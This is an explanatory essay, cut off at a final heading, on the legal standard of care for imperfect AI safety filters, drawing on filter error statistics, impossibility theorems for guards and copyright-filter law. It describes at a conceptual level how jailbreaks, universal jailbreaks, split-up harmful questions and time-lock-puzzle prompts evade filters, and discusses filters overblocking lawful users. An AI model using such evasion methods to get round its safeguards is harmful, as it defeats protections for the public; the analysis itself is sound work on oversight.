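# What standard of care regulators should expect from imperfect AI safety filters

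## How filters err and what a standard of care is

A safety filter is software that checks what people ask an AI model, or what the model answers, and blocks anything it scores as harmful. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to keep their products from helping with weapons, computer intrusion or self-harm. The filters miss some harmful requests, often because someone has found a jailbreak, which is a way of wording or arranging requests so that the model gives help its safeguards should block. They also block harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

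When a filter misses a harmful request and someone is injured as a result, or when it obstructs lawful users, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the developer was careful enough. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects, and for AI filters it is still developing. Copyright law has dealt with this problem for longer, because video platforms began filtering uploads for infringing material in the 2000s, and lawmakers, judges and uploaders have argued about the mistakes since.

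### Matching a file and judging a text

Copyright filters and AI safety filters mostly work in different ways. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach distinguish systems that match content against known examples from systems that classify new content.

A matching filter looks for copies of files that somebody has already identified. Software converts each identified file into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with the stored list. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which record features that people notice (corners in an image, sound frequencies over time) and change only slightly when someone crops the picture or adds a watermark. An ordinary cryptographic hash would miss these altered copies, because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different string.

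Content ID, YouTube's copyright system, is the best-known example. It compares each upload with reference files that copyright owners supply. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the owner's settings determine whether YouTube blocks a matching video, runs advertisements on it or only tracks its viewing figures.

Matching can miss copies of the very content it is meant to catch. After a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch mosque murders in 2019, users tried to upload copies to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours, many of them with watermarks or other edits. Facebook's systems automatically stopped about 1.2 million of those attempts, according to company figures reported by Gorwa and colleagues. Roughly 300,000 got past the automatic block, even though Facebook wanted the video removed.

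The larger problem with copyright filters is that a correct match may still be a lawful use. American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", for instance in parody or teaching, and a fingerprint doesn't show why something was copied. *Content ID and Fair Use*, an early post by Zack, a YouTube product manager, gives the example of a baby dancing to one minute of a pop song and a university lecture on copyright law that plays the same minute. Content ID might treat the two identically. YouTube let owners use the length of the match, or its share of the video, as a stand-in for context. Gorwa and colleagues point out that a system can get better at recognising a song without getting any better at recognising infringement, so better fingerprints would not solve this problem.

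An AI safety filter usually has no reference file. People can phrase a dangerous request in endless ways, so the filter has to generalise from examples, and it is normally a trained model itself. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a much smaller program that reads the main model's internal activity as that model produces an answer.

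Developers combine these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filter against weapons-related requests, which runs a probe that needs little compute on every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more compute. The classifier checks the answer together with the question, because an answer full of code words can look innocent on its own.

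Copyright filters and AI safety filters are more alike for legal purposes than they seem, because both make a quick decision in place of a slower judgment that depends on context. A copyright filter can check whether two recordings are the same, but a match is not always an infringement. Whether a request is harmful cannot be checked in the same way, because it depends on a policy and often on who is asking. For example, an attacker may run a network scan, but so may the company's own security staff.

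### Two errors and one threshold

Most classifier filters give each item a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks it. A harmless item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful item that scores below it is a false negative, or a miss.

Three ratios describe the result, and people confuse them constantly. The definitions in Google's machine-learning course are standard:

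- Recall is the share of all harmful items that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase misses. Matching filters have a similar setting. YouTube, for example, lets copyright owners set how long a match must be before Content ID claims the video.

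Someone has to choose how strict a filter is, and the choice often starts with how many refusals the developer will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their experimental classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. For a given classifier, the refusal rate then determines how much harmful content it misses.

The trade-off holds for a given filter, but a better filter can reduce both errors at once. In the same paper's figures, refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% with Anthropic's older system to 0.050% with its newest, and serious jailbreaks found by paid attackers fell from about 19 to 5 per million attempts. The figure of 5 is rough because it rests on a single successful attack. A developer can therefore face two different complaints, that it set the filter's strictness badly or that it kept an outdated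 filter.

### Why a rare harm produces mostly false alarms

In an example with invented numbers, a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 95 harmful exchanges, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,095 blocks are correct.

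This filter is working properly. Its false positive rate is tiny, but that rate applies to a group 100,000 times larger than the one the filter is meant to catch. The table shows the same traffic at two other thresholds, again with made-up rates.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges stopped, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (blocks readily) | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
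| Middle | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High (blocks seldom) | 80 | about 500 | 14% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one stops four more harmful exchanges and about 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those four harmful exchanges would have led to. The high setting has the best precision in the table, but it lets through four times as many harmful exchanges as the middle one.

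Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The middle setting classifies about 99.95% of exchanges correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.999% of the time, since it would be wrong only 100 times in 10 million.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, and the base rate depends on what the filter is looking for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the imaginary filter caught 95% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest, about half of its flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitoring tools, uses a much broader category, malicious queries, and puts them at roughly 8% of real-world use. At that base rate, a filter with the same error rates would have more than 99%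 of its flags right.

Published test results can therefore mislead a regulator who reads them quickly. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the test sets, probably a far larger share than real operators see. If 2% of sessions were attacks, one of the researchers' own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates, about 80% of its alerts would be correct on a test set split evenly between attacks and normal sessions.

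They also found that changing only the proportion of tricky harmless cases moved that detector's precision from 3.9% to 11.7%. Filters make most of their false positives on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For a weapons filter, these tend to come from biologists, and for a hacking filter, from security engineers. The average false positive rate over all users can therefore be very low even when one profession finds the product close to useless.

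Low precision alone does not show that a filter is bad. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Doctors still screen because a second test follows. A filter's false flag likewise has no noticeable effect on the user if it only sends a conversation to a closer check, but it does serious harm if it closes an account. To judge the 5,000 wrong blocks in the example, regulators would want to know what happened to those users next, whether they could appeal, and what the 95 correct blocks prevented.

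People complain about wrong blocks, but most misses go unnoticed, so a developer seldom knows its filter's true recall in live use. Even the false positive rate is hard to measure. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% on live traffic is the share of all queries that the system refused, rightly or wrongly. Because harmful queries are so rare, it is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

### What the law asks after an error

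In common-law countries an injured person usually sues for negligence. The person must prove duty, breach, causation and injury (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The Supreme Court of Canada uses nearly the same list, which the UBC Wiki quotes.

Duty means that the defendant owed the injured person some care. This is seldom in dispute, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. Filters complicate the question because the harm typically comes through a third person, the one who wrote the jailbreak. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, some courts have shielded gun makers from suits over misuse by buyers, while others have allowed suits against other manufacturers over missing safeguards to proceed. The outcome depends largely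 on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and AI companies that publish warnings about misuse will have trouble denying that it was.

Breach means that the defendant fell short of the standard of care. The usual standard is reasonable care, or what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances. Choi notes that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax, but that the law does not expect developers to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. Doctors and lawyers are held to a more lenient standard, customary care, which requires only that they follow an accepted practice of their profession. Choi thinks this standard arguably fits AI better while methods are changing so fast. Under customary care, a developer whose filter threshold resembled its competitors' would probably not be in breach. Under reasonable care, a court could find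 that all of them had set the threshold too high. Courts often decide such questions by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the carelessness, and that the link between them is not too remote. If a developer carelessly runs no filter, and an attacker uses a jailbreak that would have beaten the best filter on the market, a claim might well fail because even that filter would not have prevented the injury. The miss rate of a good filter is therefore evidence in a case against a developer who used a bad filter or none.

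Negligence law starts to treat the two errors differently when it considers injury. It mainly compensates bodily harm and property damage, while courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and leave them to contract. A false negative can put someone in hospital. A false positive usually wastes an afternoon or loses the user some advertising income, and the user often has no negligence claim for either. If lawsuits were the only pressure on developers, they would have good reason to set thresholds low and block freely. Customers push the other way because a chatbot that refuses too much isn't worth paying for, but it would be rash to assume that the two pressures balance.

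An alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. In the example, the developer would have to pay for any injury caused by the five misses, however good the filter, and nobody would need to ask whether the threshold was sensible. Judges already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges are reluctant to add more.

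A safe harbour, by contrast, is a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets conditions set out in advance, such as running a certain kind of test or answering complaints within a certain time. This gives the company certainty, but it protects the public only as much as the conditions do. Without such a rule, meeting a regulator's requirements normally helps a defendant but does not rule out liability.

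Another distinction from contract law fits filters well. In its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Failing to achieve the result breaches the first duty, but someone who owes best efforts is not at fault for failing if they did what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do. Under the *Principles*, which duty a contract creates depends partly on how risky the task normally is and how much the other party can influence the outcome.

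These rules govern contracts, and a stranger injured with the help of a jailbroken chatbot has no contract to rely on, but the same reasoning applies. A copyright filter cannot find a song until the owner supplies a reference file, and an AI filter faces people who are trying to defeat it. Both facts are reasons against requiring a guaranteed result. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive holds the platforms it covers to "best efforts", and much of the later debate has been about what those words require.

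A duty to let nothing harmful through would put every developer in breach, since no filter in use achieves this and there are proofs that a perfect one cannot exist. But requiring developers only to try would excuse almost anything. A court or regulator looking at the five misses and the 5,000 wrong blocks needs a standard between these two, and so has to decide which of the errors count as fault.

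## What theory proves about perfect filters

Computer scientists have proved that no perfect filter can exist for certain kinds of rule, or under certain limits on computing power. Developers could cite such a proof to excuse almost any failure, and critics could cite it to dismiss filters altogether. Whether either group would be right depends on the proof's assumptions.

### Rules that a program can check

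The most general result comes from Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They start with three definitions:

- A generator is a program that takes a prompt and some random numbers and produces a finite text. It stands in for the language model.
- A policy is a set of forbidden texts.
- A guard, their word for a filter, is a program that reads the prompt and the text and always answers either "block" or "pass".

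A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text that the generator can produce and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is trivial, because a guard can block every forbidden text by blocking everything, or pass every permitted text by passing everything.

The main theorem assumes that the generator can produce every possible finite text, given the right prompt and random numbers. In that case, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the correct answer on whether the policy forbids it.

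A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can read the text once, compare it with the list and stop. Some rules that look at context are decidable too, such as banning a word unless a particular second word immediately follows it.

A rule about what a program will do when it runs is usually undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids any program that deletes the user's files. A program could carry out a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends. To classify it, the guard must determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Running the program and waiting does not settle the question, because a calculation that is still going after a year might end tomorrow or never. A policy that forbids only programs that delete files within their first million steps avoids this problem, because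 the guard can run each program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it deletes any.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard runs it on every text and follows the answer. For the other direction, Amer and colleagues turn an exact guard into a decision algorithm:

1. Take any text, and suppose that an exact guard exists.
2. Try every combination of prompt and random numbers, in a fixed order, until the generator produces that text. The search must end, because the generator can produce every text.
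3. Give the guard this prompt and this text.
4. Read off the verdict. It is correct, because the guard is exact.

These steps work for every text, so together they decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no such procedure can exist, so neither can an exact guard. The argument does not depend on how the guard works inside, so using a second language model as the guard does not help.

Every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many texts. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and have an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A guard that catches every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and one that never blocks a permitted text must miss infinitely many forbidden ones. A randomised guard will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

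The paper's appendix also shows that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine for every possible guard, given its code, whether it ever misses a forbidden text. An inspector may still be able to determine this for a particular guard.

Most AI safety rules concern what a text leads people to do, and Amer and colleagues prove a version of their result for those rules too. They assume a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Human readers are nothing like this, and Amer and colleagues add that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". It therefore does not cover an ordinary rule such as "do not help anyone make a nerve agent". More basically, that rule doesn't pick out a definite set of texts until somebody specifies what counts as help. Exact enforcement might be possible if help is defined by a text's wording, but not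 if it is defined by the text's consequences.

### Length limits and forbidden actions

Real models also don't meet the theorem's main assumption, because they stop at a maximum length. A length limit allows only finitely many texts, so an exact guard exists in principle, as a table that lists the right answer for each text. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the right table from the length limit.

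The table would also be far too large to build. If a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. No court would blame a developer for failing to build such a table. But the theorem does not prove that any particular chatbot lacks an exact filter, and an expert witness who told a court that it does would be overstating the result.

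AI agents allow a more useful exception. A guard reads a program before it runs, while a monitor, in the paper's terms, watches its actions as they happen and can stop it before the next one. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list, so it can be exact. No guard can always tell from a program's code whether it will delete files, but a monitor can wait for the delete command and refuse it. Similarly, a company whose AI agent pays invoices could block every payment above a set amount, whatever text had led the agent to attempt it.

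This works only if somebody can list the harmful actions in terms the system recognises, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. Amer and colleagues cite research on side channels, unintended routes by which information leaks out of a computer, as a reason to check those conditions. Some harmful programs also do nothing unusual. They may only write a file whose contents are harmful.

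When the violation is the delivery of a text, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about poisons, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, and the original difficulty returns. Contract law distinguishes between a duty to achieve a result and a duty of best efforts. A regulator could reasonably impose the first duty for named actions at a boundary that the developer fully controls, but that would be much harder to justify for a rule about what a text means or causes.

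### Filters with less computing power than the model

Decidability is about whether any algorithm can solve a problem, however slowly. Real filters have to respond in a fraction of a second, and a separate line of research covers what they can do with limited computing power.

That work builds on *Position*, a 2024 conference paper by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues on the limits of censoring model outputs. *Position* had already shown that a filter cannot always classify outputs that describe programs, which is half of the later theorem for one class of policies. It also showed that filtering fails even for texts of limited length if the user can decode something that the filter cannot.

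Their paper also pointed out that an attacker can split a harmful question into several innocent ones and combine the answers. If the policy covers one text at a time, even an exact guard would pass every answer. Amer and colleagues leave such combinations out of their analysis. A regulator who wants a filter to catch them has to write a rule that covers whole conversations or accounts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned to the cost of filtering. The conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, has a more cautious title and states the assumptions more prominently. For filters that read prompts, the main ones are these:

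- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects.
- It sits outside the model. Its makers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, when it is in use.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have had candidates since 1996.

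Ball and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter works. An attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from harmless ones, and needs no secret arrangement with the model.

The theorem shows that some models have this weakness, not that all of them do. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof, and they concede in the 2025 version that its behaviour may be contrived. They answer that attacks which look artificial on paper tend to turn up later. In 2016, for instance, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. The analogy is a fair warning, but a court can't use it to estimate how often a real filter fails. In a small experiment by Ball and colleagues, two public filters missed 34% and 79% of a set of known jailbreak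 prompts. This illustrates that those filters were weak but doesn't test the theorem.

The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that developers mostly use filter models much smaller than the main model, because a large filter would slow the product down and add to its cost. A court could ask a developer about its choice to save money this way.

The result for filters that read the model's answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only where the harm is hard to see in the text. The paper's example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop clients with certain characteristics. According to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem would be little help to a developer whose filter let through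 a plain recipe for a bomb.

Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, and that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. The first conclusion goes further than the mathematics. A proof that low-compute external filters fail for some models does not establish how much a larger budget would reduce errors for a given model, or whether equal spending would be enough. The case for access is better. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers is in much the same position as the filters in the proof. The theorems cover only filters outside the model, so they do not rule out success for filters that use its internals, such as the probes Anthropic runs on its models' internal activity.

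### A standards body's reading of impossibility

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes more broadly that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails, whatever the policy. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes technical standards.

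This conflicts with Amer and colleagues' result that decidable policies, such as lists of banned phrases, have exact guards. The problem seems to be in Vassilev's proof. The statement he shows to be unprovable is about the length of the programs that could output a given prompt. A checker might well be unable to prove that statement and still recognise the prompt as forbidden, a possibility the proof needs to rule out but does not.

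His practical observation is better supported. Current models accept such long inputs that no organisation could test every possible prompt, so developers have to search for the dangerous ones. NIST's June 2026 announcement of the paper recommends constant red-teaming (testing in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards), continuous updates against newly found attacks, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

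That advice would be sound even without the proof. But NIST's response also matters for the standard of care. As a standards body, it treated an impossibility result as a reason for more work after release, so a developer that installed a filter and then left it alone for two years could not cite NIST in its defence.

### What the theorems leave to measurement

The decidability theorem is about how many texts a guard misjudges, regardless of how often each one occurs. A guard could misjudge infinitely many texts that nobody will ever ask for or produce and still make almost no mistakes in daily use.

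Amer and colleagues show that undecidability puts no lower limit on a guard's average error rate. For any pattern of use and any tolerance above zero, some finite collection of texts accounts for all of that use except a share smaller than the tolerance. If the tolerance is one in a million, a guard that passes only the permitted texts in the collection never misses a forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, but there is no general recipe for building one, because someone has to know which texts in the collection the policy permits.

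A developer whose filter refuses one in twenty questions from nurses therefore cannot use the theorem as an excuse. The refusals may come from a bad threshold, poor training data or a filter that is too small, and a court would have to compare the filter with the available alternatives. The same reasoning refutes the claim that filters are useless because they cannot be perfect.

Average error has a weakness of its own, because attackers choose their requests. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

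expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output causes. The bound also holds for decidable policies.

In the invented service from the previous section, 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and the filter misses 5 of them. If each miss causes at least $1 million of harm, the total is at least $5 million. If the attackers share a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and all 100 requests get through, the harm rises to at least $100 million. The filter's total errors, including about 5,000 wrongly blocked exchanges, rise only from about 5,005 to about 5,100. The error rate is still about 0.05% of traffic, so anyone who watched only that average would hardly notice the change.

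### Writing a rule that names its errors

If a rule forbids a system from ever producing outputs with a certain meaning or effect, no developer can comply exactly by inspecting outputs. Amer and colleagues advise regulators to instead specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and to name who reviews the mistakes.

Under that advice, a ban on "any help with biological weapons" might turn into something like this, with made-up figures:

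- **Use:** In a random sample of the last three months' traffic, the filter wrongly blocks at most 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges, and at most 1 in 100 of those from working biologists.
- **Adversary:** Ten experts with ordinary user accounts and 500 hours between them get forbidden help on at most 1 of 50 test questions.
- **Review:** A named team examines every reported miss, answers appeals from blocked users within a week, and has the power to change the filter or switch the service off.

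A developer can fail each of these tests, and a court can determine whether it did. Under the original ban, breaches would be inevitable, so the regulator would have to decide privately which ones to pursue.

The clause on review needs the most care because Amer and colleagues warn that a human approval step does little on its own. Reviewers need enough information, time and authority to refuse or revise what the system does, and blaming a reviewer after an accident does not show that they had any of these.

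Wrong blocks are limited because overblocking can be dangerous. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar technique that an engineer needs to spot a weakness. Amer and colleagues argue that high stakes increase the harm from withholding a warning or remedy, so a regulator has to examine that harm as well as the harm from unsafe output. This is their reply to the objection that, when the stakes are high enough, any unsafe output is intolerable and the filter should block whatever is doubtful. They admit that their theorem does not show that the blocked texts are valuable. Several texts may also serve the same need, so a filter could block many of them and still let one useful answer through.

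For some requests, no rewording of the rule will separate defenders from attackers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, who both have less computing power or information than the AI. They prove that giving public advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off. In such cases, even if a filter classified every answer correctly, the regulator would still have to decide how much help to defenders is worth giving up.

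Error-rate rules have drawbacks that the theorems do not address. The adversary specified in a rule is a guess about future attackers, and a single new jailbreak can make last year's test results worthless. Developers may also stop improving once they reach the permitted rate, or lobby for an easy test. These are reasons to update the tests often and to keep a general duty of care alongside the error-rate limits. Officials may also find it hard to endorse any rate above zero for help with a weapon. An absolute ban would avoid that difficulty, but the filter would still miss some requests, at a rate that nobody had examined. The theorems do not determine the right rate, and Amer and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

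## What copyright laws and courts required of filters

Legislators and judges writing internet copyright rules also had to decide which errors to excuse, and they almost never specified an error rate. In the United States, filtering is voluntary, and a host has a defence if it responds properly to complaints. The European Union in effect requires large upload platforms to run filters but forbids them to block lawful uploads. German law implements both duties through thresholds and deadlines.

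### Section 512 and false claims

Congress added section 512 to the US Copyright Act in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It gives companies that store users' files a safe harbour from damages for those users' infringements. The main conditions are these:

- The company removes material promptly after a copyright owner sends a valid notice, or after it learns of the infringement in some other way.
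- It earns no money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carries it out.

A host keeps this protection even if it never looks for infringement. YouTube's Content ID therefore goes well beyond what the safe harbour requires.

An uploader can contest a mistaken removal only after it happens, by sending a counter-notice that swears to a good-faith belief that the removal was an error. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner sues first. A lawful video can therefore be offline for two or three weeks even when everybody follows the rules, and a clip about an election may no longer be useful by then.

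Section 512 also shields the host from the uploader's claims over a removal made in good faith, as long as the host follows the counter-notice procedure. A host that takes down everything anyone complains about is therefore protected against both the copyright owner and the uploader. If it leaves a disputed video up because it thinks the use is fair, it risks damages if a court disagrees. Congress gave hosts a financial reason to overblock, although it did not require them to.

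Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages caused by its wrongful removal, including lawyers' fees. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices.

The leading case is *Lenz v. Universal*. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing while a Prince song played in the background. Universal had YouTube remove it, and YouTube put it back about six weeks later. Lenz sued under section 512(f), and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an owner must consider whether a use is fair before sending a notice. But the judges held that an owner's honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018 without a trial.

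This standard is close to a rule against lying and requires far less than reasonable care. It is also hard to apply to automated claims, because software that compares fingerprints has no belief about fair use. The judges suggested in their first opinion, in 2015, that algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use, but they deleted that passage from the final version, which left the question open. Most Content ID claims are made under YouTube's own rules rather than through statutory notices, so section 512(f) probably does not apply to them.

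### Cox v. Sony and companies that do little

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court sharply reduced the liability that the copyright safe harbour protects against, which made the safe harbour less valuable.

The case concerned Cox, an internet provider with millions of customers. A monitoring company had told Cox of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the record companies thought this was inadequate and sued. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019 for more than 10,000 works, Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which means responsibility for helping someone else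 infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed that finding too. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, although Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the majority's reasoning. Under the majority's test, a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

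Sotomayor agreed that nobody had shown the necessary intent, but Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes her objection that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability". She also warned that the rule would "eviscerate" the safe harbour. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* explains her point that internet providers would have nothing to fear even if they made no effort to police their subscribers.

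She seems to be right about contributory liability. A company that ignores every notice loses the safe harbour, but it may not need it to avoid this liability. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the decision to mean that section 512 creates only defences, so failing to meet its conditions does not in itself make a company liable.

Platforms that host videos have more reason for caution than Cox did. After the decision, a host can still be vicariously liable if it profits from infringement it could control, and a company can still be liable for its own copying. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA rules for extra protection. That is probably correct for large platforms with advertising income. A small service that profits little from its users' infringements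 now has much less legal reason to act on complaints.

*Cox* does not settle what AI developers owe to people who suffer injuries, because it is a copyright decision, and negligence depends on the care a developer took and does not require intent. If courts did apply the intent test to injuries, they would excuse nearly every developer whose filter fails, since developers rarely want a jailbreak to succeed. Legislators who plan to reward good AI filters with a safe harbour can also learn from *Cox* that developers will meet the conditions only if they face real liability outside the safe harbour.

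### Europe's early refusals

European judges first dealt with filters when copyright owners asked courts to impose them. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers, wanted an internet provider to screen all its customers' traffic for pirated music. In *Netlog* (2012), it wanted a social network to screen everything its users stored. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled out both orders because they would have made the companies check everybody's communications, indefinitely and at their own expense, and EU law already banned such general monitoring duties. Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, points out that the judges also worried about privacy, and about free expression, since a filter that could not tell lawful from unlawful content well enough might block lawful communications.

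Later rulings allowed narrower duties. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the court accepted that a judge may order a social network to remove a post the judge has found illegal, along with identical and equivalent posts. The network could use automated tools for this because it did not have to assess legality itself.

In June 2021, in a case about YouTube and a file-hosting service, the CJEU went further. It held that a platform itself infringes copyright if it knows, or should know, that users are generally sharing protected works illegally and it fails to install the technology that a "reasonably diligent operator" would use. The court restated this test in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). The test is essentially a negligence standard, and a platform that knows about infringement and does nothing could be liable under it but not under *Cox*.

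### Article 17 clause by clause

By then the EU had written a special rule for upload platforms, Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive. It covers commercial services that give the public access to large amounts of copyrighted work uploaded by users, such as YouTube. Non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces and private cloud storage are outside it. The parts that bear on filters are as follows:

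- Paragraphs 1 and 3 make the platform itself responsible for publishing its users' uploads. It needs permission from the owners, and it can't rely on the ordinary exemption for hosts.
- Paragraph 4 lets a platform without permission escape liability if it proves three things. It made best efforts to get a licence. It also made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out specific works that owners had identified to it. And it removed works promptly after a well-founded notice and made best efforts to keep them from returning.
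- Paragraph 5 makes these duties proportionate. Judges consider the type, audience and size of the service, the kind of works involved, and whether suitable tools exist and what they cost.
- Paragraph 6 relaxes the duties for platforms that are less than three years old and have an annual turnover below €10 million. They must seek licences and act on notices, but need to keep removed works from returning only if they have more than 5 million monthly visitors.
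- Paragraph 7 forbids results that block lawful uploads. Users everywhere in the EU must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.
- Paragraph 8 rules out any general monitoring duty.
- Paragraph 9 gives users a complaints procedure without undue delay, human review of decisions to block, an out-of-court way to settle disputes, and access to the courts. Owners who ask for a block must justify the request. (The Digital Services Act later created complaint rights for other kinds of content.)

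The platform bears the burden of proof. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU in the Polish case, described the system as essentially liability for negligence.

Under the directive's preamble, a judge measures that care by considering whether the platform took all the steps a "diligent operator" would take, given industry best practices, how well the measures work, and the state of the art, including likely developments. This is stricter than customary care, because a platform with an average filter might fall short if better ones were available at a reasonable cost. The preamble also accepts that for some kinds of content, waiting for a notice may be the only proportionate method.

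The condition that owners must first identify their works is the hardest to apply to AI developers, because nobody can supply reference files for every dangerous question. The nearest equivalent would be a report of a particular jailbreak. Once a researcher had sent the developer a working example, a rule modelled on paragraph 4 would require the developer to act on it promptly and make best efforts to block close variants. What counts as a close variant would be disputed, as it was for copyright.

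### Poland's challenge and prior restraint

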